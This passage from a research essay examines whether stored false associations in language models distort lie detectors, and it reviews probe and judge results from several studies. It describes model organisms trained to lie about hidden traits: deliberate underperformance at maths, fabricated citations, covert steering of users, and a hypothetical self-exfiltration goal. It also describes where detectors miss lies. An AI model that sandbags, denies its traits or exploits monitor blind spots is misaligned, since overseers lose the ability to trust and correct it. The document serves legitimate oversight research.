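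An implanted falsehood usually has to replace a fact the model had already learned. The model may still store that fact, and an adversarial probe could be reading it. With an ordinary false belief, the model may never have learned the correct answer. The basketball player example is more like an implanted falsehood in this respect, because the model stores both "basketball" and "baseball".

The most important difference is that these researchers wanted the model to use the false claim, whereas an inert association has no effect. Stopping the same training early could produce something closer to an inert association. Slocum and colleagues found that models usually began to give the false answer after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. A researcher could save copies of the model before then, keep those whose answers are all still correct, and apply a truth probe to each. If the probe already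 classified the false claim as true, and removing the new association changed none of the answers, the probe would indicate a belief that the model did not use.

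## What inert associations would do to lie detectors

In most research on lie detection, a lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false. Everyday usage also requires an intention to deceive, but researchers often leave that out. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "knowing falsehood" for any statement a model believes to be false, even if the statement is true.

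*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adds that the model must know it is lying in the context where it does so, whereas some earlier studies required only that it hold the opposite belief in some context. The difference matters if beliefs are fragmented. Suppose a model relies on "baseball" when it chooses presents for the basketball player and on "basketball" when it answers questions about her. Its answer "basketball" could count as a lie under the looser rule but is honest under the stricter one.

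On any of these definitions, a detector that is wrong about what the model believes will also be wrong about whether it lied.

### Two errors

Suppose the model believes that the player plays basketball, but a lie detector registers the inert association with baseball as its belief. The detector then gives these verdicts:

| What the model says | What it is | Detector's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She plays basketball | Honest | Lie |
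| She plays baseball | Lie | Honest |
| She plays tennis | Lie | Lie |

The first row is a false alarm, which can happen every time the model answers the question honestly. The second is a miss, which should be rarer because it requires a lie that happens to match the stray association.

An association can make a lie detector less accurate even if it is too weak to change how the detector classifies most answers. Suppose a detector gives each answer a suspicion score. Honest answers average 0 and lies average 3, both in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off of 2.33 flags 1% of honest answers and catches 75% of lies. If the baseball association adds 1 to the score of "basketball" and subtracts 1 from the score of "baseball", the detector flags about 9% of honest answers about the player and catches only 37% of the lies that say "baseball".

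Because most answers are honest, even a low rate of false alarms can swamp the real ones. In another invented example, a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are lies, and the detector catches 90. If inert associations cause false alarms on 2% of the 9,900 honest answers, they add

0.02 × 9,900 = 198

false alarms. Only 90 of the 288 alarms are then real, or 31%. If the rate were 0.1% instead of 2%, there would be about 10 false alarms, and 90% of the alarms would be real. Nobody has measured this rate.

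Balanced accuracy, a common measure of detectors, would hardly reflect the problem. It averages the share of lies that the detector catches and the share of honest answers that it passes. The detector with 198 false alarms scores (90% + 98%) / 2 = 94%, although more than two thirds of its alarms are wrong.

### How well detectors work

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the cut-off using the top 1% of scores for individual tokens, instead of first averaging the scores within each response as the method described. With the cut-off corrected, detection on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

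Cooney and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, then compared four detectors:

- a judge, which is another language model that reads the tested model's written reasoning as well as its answer
- a probe based on the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on activations from factual statements that follow instructions to be honest or deceptive
- the "Did you lie?" probe, which reads activations from the model's answer to that follow-up question
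- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a possible lie and uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no".

They first told 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie when answering trivia questions. They asked each model only questions it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so it presumably knew the answers. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models.

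The second test used 13 model organisms, which are models that the researchers had deliberately trained to have a known trait and to deny it. One always assumed that the user was a woman. Others made up citations or did badly on purpose at maths questions in English. When a user asked about the trait, the model acknowledged it in its written reasoning and denied it in its answer. The table shows median results for these models, and for the corresponding base models told to lie:

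| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill method | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. This overstates how well it detects lies, because the judge reads the model's written reasoning, and Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies in which that reasoning revealed the belief.

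Part of the drop in balanced accuracy comes from the cut-offs, which the researchers set so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses. AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off, and by that measure the first probe was still well above chance. To look for other causes, the researchers put the instructions about the user's gender in a prompt instead of training the model to follow them. The first and third detectors were near chance even then, so they seem to detect this kind of lie poorly whatever its origin. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that the training itself caused its drop.

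Other studies also find that detectors do worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies. Cooney and colleagues report that earlier detectors performed near chance in many settings on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of prompted and trained lies. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector had an overall AUROC of 0.94 for an 8-billion-parameter model. It separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but could barely detect lies the model told without instructions. Only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive responses were uninstructed, so they had little effect on the overall score. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to detect other models' lies. On unfamiliar cases, the trained detectors did barely better than models that were only prompted.

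Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI have since had much better results. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts covering 28 kinds of material. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token in the last exchange, instead of one layer and one token. On seven kinds of organism from Cooney and colleagues' study, its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. The comparison isn't exact because the two teams used different sets of honest answers and different versions of the models.

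In that comparison, the model's context still included its written reasoning, which stated the hidden trait. Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran the test with the reasoning removed and the question "Did you respond truthfully?" added. The median AUROC across eight organisms was then 0.91, but the probe caught only about 40% of lies at a cut-off that flagged at most 2% of honest answers. If 100 of 10,000 answers were lies, the probe would catch about 40 of them and could wrongly flag up to 198 honest answers.

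One of their organisms gives good evidence that a probe can detect information that isn't in the text. It steers some users towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. Another organism, which has no such goal, gives the same denial honestly. With the reasoning removed, the two transcripts have the same structure, yet the probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995. Reading the activations was not always necessary, though, because the probability that a model gave to "No" over "Yes" when asked if it had been truthful had a median AUROC of 0.91 across the eight organisms, the same as the probe.

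### Testing a detector requires knowing what the model believes

To measure how often a detector is right, a researcher needs answers already labelled as honest or as lies. To label them, she has to know what the model believed when it gave them, which is what the detector was meant to reveal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this is the main obstacle to progress. They focus mostly on strategic deception, in which a model tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal, but the same difficulty applies to lies.

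A model may say something false without representing it as false. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only a response to the name, much as a stick insect deceives predators without intending to. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

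A model may also be writing fiction. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) puts a model under pressure to lie, then asks it separately what it believes, and counts a contradiction as dishonest. In one scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and professional calm, as a novelist might. Smith and colleagues doubt that it was trying to deceive anyone.

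The prompt may instead have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. A researcher who knows that Gemini normally gives its own name might label "I am Qwen" as a lie. But Gemini kept to this identity unless it was questioned extensively, while it almost always dropped a character from the benchmark when told to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that Gemini probably came to believe the prompt.

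Even a deliberately wrong answer may not be an attempt to deceive. In an early version of one Liars' Bench test, a user says that the right answer to a question about viruses will help them build a biological weapon, and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to obstruct the user. Some labels in this kind of test are also doubtful because the answer key may be wrong. When Cooney and colleagues had a second model check one model's answers, the second model disagreed with the answer key in 34% of the cases labelled as lies.

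Cooney and colleagues sort the evidence for a model's beliefs into three kinds: what the model says and does, what its internals contain, and how someone instilled the belief. They consider no single kind sufficient. For their own organisms, they relied mainly on the written reasoning, but also checked whether the trait affected tasks outside the training data. One task asked the model that took its user to be a woman to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. In tests like this, the better pair of gender organisms acted on the intended gender in 78% of cases on average.

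These checks can test detectors only on lies that some method has already exposed. They omit lies that no current method can expose, so detectors may look better than they are.

Inert associations make the choice of evidence for labeling answers especially important. If a researcher labels answers by what the model consistently says under a neutral prompt, an inert association doesn't affect the labels. The model's "basketball" is labeled "honest", and a detector that flags it has visibly made a mistake. But if she labels answers by reading the model's internals, the same association could distort both the label and the detector's output. An honest answer would then be labeled a lie, and the detector would appear to be right when it flagged it.

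One way to avoid the problem is to study falsehoods that researchers didn't create. Models developed in China often make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. According to *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), asking the same model to judge its own answer detects these statements well. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on them for all but the smallest model. But another model labeled the answers by judging whether they were true, so the labels don't distinguish lies from sincere belief in the official account. Sincere belief seems unlikely in at least one case, where the same model answered a question about Hong Kong's 2019 elections truthfully in one attempt and largely deceptively in another.

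Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that act as well as talk, since actions can contradict statements. If a model says "basketball" and buys basketball shoes for the player, both are evidence against it believing that the player's sport is baseball. They also propose games in which lying is sometimes an advantage. If two equally good players compete and only one has a lie detector, a useful detector should help that player win more often. This test doesn't require labels for individual statements, but it wouldn't show which kinds of error the detector made. Finally, they propose comparing a belief that stays the same across contexts with one that changes easily, to learn when a researcher can assume that a belief found in one context holds in another.

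### Two hopes for lie detectors

How much harm an inert association does depends on what people want from a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes. The weak hope is that lie detectors will be one of several tools for checking a model, in which case they can be useful even if they respond to something that only correlates with lying. The strong hope is that they will support confident claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model is being honest. One such claim is that there is less than a 5% chance that a certain model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control.

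For the weak hope, inert associations mainly cause wasted work. Investigating 198 false alarms to find 90 lies is still much quicker than checking 10,000 answers. An investigator can check an alarm by asking the model further questions, looking at what it does and reading its reasoning. False alarms from a stored association should also recur on the same subject, so once she has established that the model doesn't believe the player plays baseball, she can discount later alarms about that player's sport. The damage would be serious only if false alarms were so common that people stopped investigating them.

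The strong hope is much more vulnerable, because it relies on the detector when other evidence is missing or untrustworthy. For example, a model with no hidden goal may have been trained on many stories about AI systems that have one. If training left an inert link between the model itself and hidden goals, its honest denial could look like a lie to the detector. The model's good behaviour might not rule out a hidden goal, since a model with one might behave well too.

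A miss would be worse, as another invented calculation shows. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model believes it has a dangerous goal. The model denies it. Her detector catches 90% of such lies and flags 2% of honest denials. If it raises no alarm, the chance that the model holds the belief falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 1.1%

Now suppose that models with such a goal sometimes carry a stray association that matches the denial, so the detector catches only half of the lies. The same silence then leaves a chance of

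(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.98) ≈ 5.4%

and the researcher can't claim that it is below 5%. Asking the question twenty times may not help, because a stored association can produce the same error every time. She would need to know how often such associations occur, or rule out this one by intervening on the model.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from achieving the strong hope, and that the weak hope remains plausible. The newer probes strengthen the case for the weak hope, but a probe that misses around 60% of lies at a strict cut-off still doesn't support confident claims about any one denial.

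### Has an inert association caused any known failure?

No published study appears to have traced a lie detector's failure to an inert association. Some researchers have identified other likely causes, such as a badly set cut-off, doubtful labels or an unfamiliar kind of lie. Von Klinski and colleagues' tests point to obedience to instructions, likelihood and the character a model is playing.

Some false alarms look just like the first error in the basketball example. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a system prompt told a model to stress the aircraft maker Boeing's commitment to safety, even if that meant leaving things out. The model answered truthfully, but a deception probe flagged the answer. It also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. The suggested explanation for the flagged truthful answers is that the probe responds to whether an answer departs from what the model's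 role requires. That would be a confounder in the probe's training, and it would not require the model to hold any false information about Boeing.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' worst result has a different explanation. Their probe caught only 5% of the lies told by the organism that does badly at maths on purpose, with an AUROC of 0.63. In its reasoning, this model tends to write that it is trained to underperform, not that it does underperform, and they suspect that this wording matters. When they put an example of the behaviour earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They infer that the model didn't necessarily believe it had the trait until something in the conversation brought it up. This is nearly the reverse of an inert association, because the trait strongly affects what the model does with maths questions but may be absent from its activations when it talks about itself.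 Alternatively, the example may have given the probe a visible contradiction to detect, because the model's deliberate mistake was now in the text right before its denial.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that inert associations are harmless, because nobody seems to have looked for one. Most reported failures are misses, and an inert association can cause a miss only when it matches the lie. False alarms on honest factual answers would be a better place to look, and existing tests must already contain many. A researcher could collect the honest, correct answers that a detector flagged, use an attribute probe to check whether the model links the subject to a wrong attribute, and remove any such link. If the suspicion score then drops below the cut-off while the model's answers stay the same, and removing an unrelated component of the same size leaves the score high, an inert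 association made the honest answer look like a lie.
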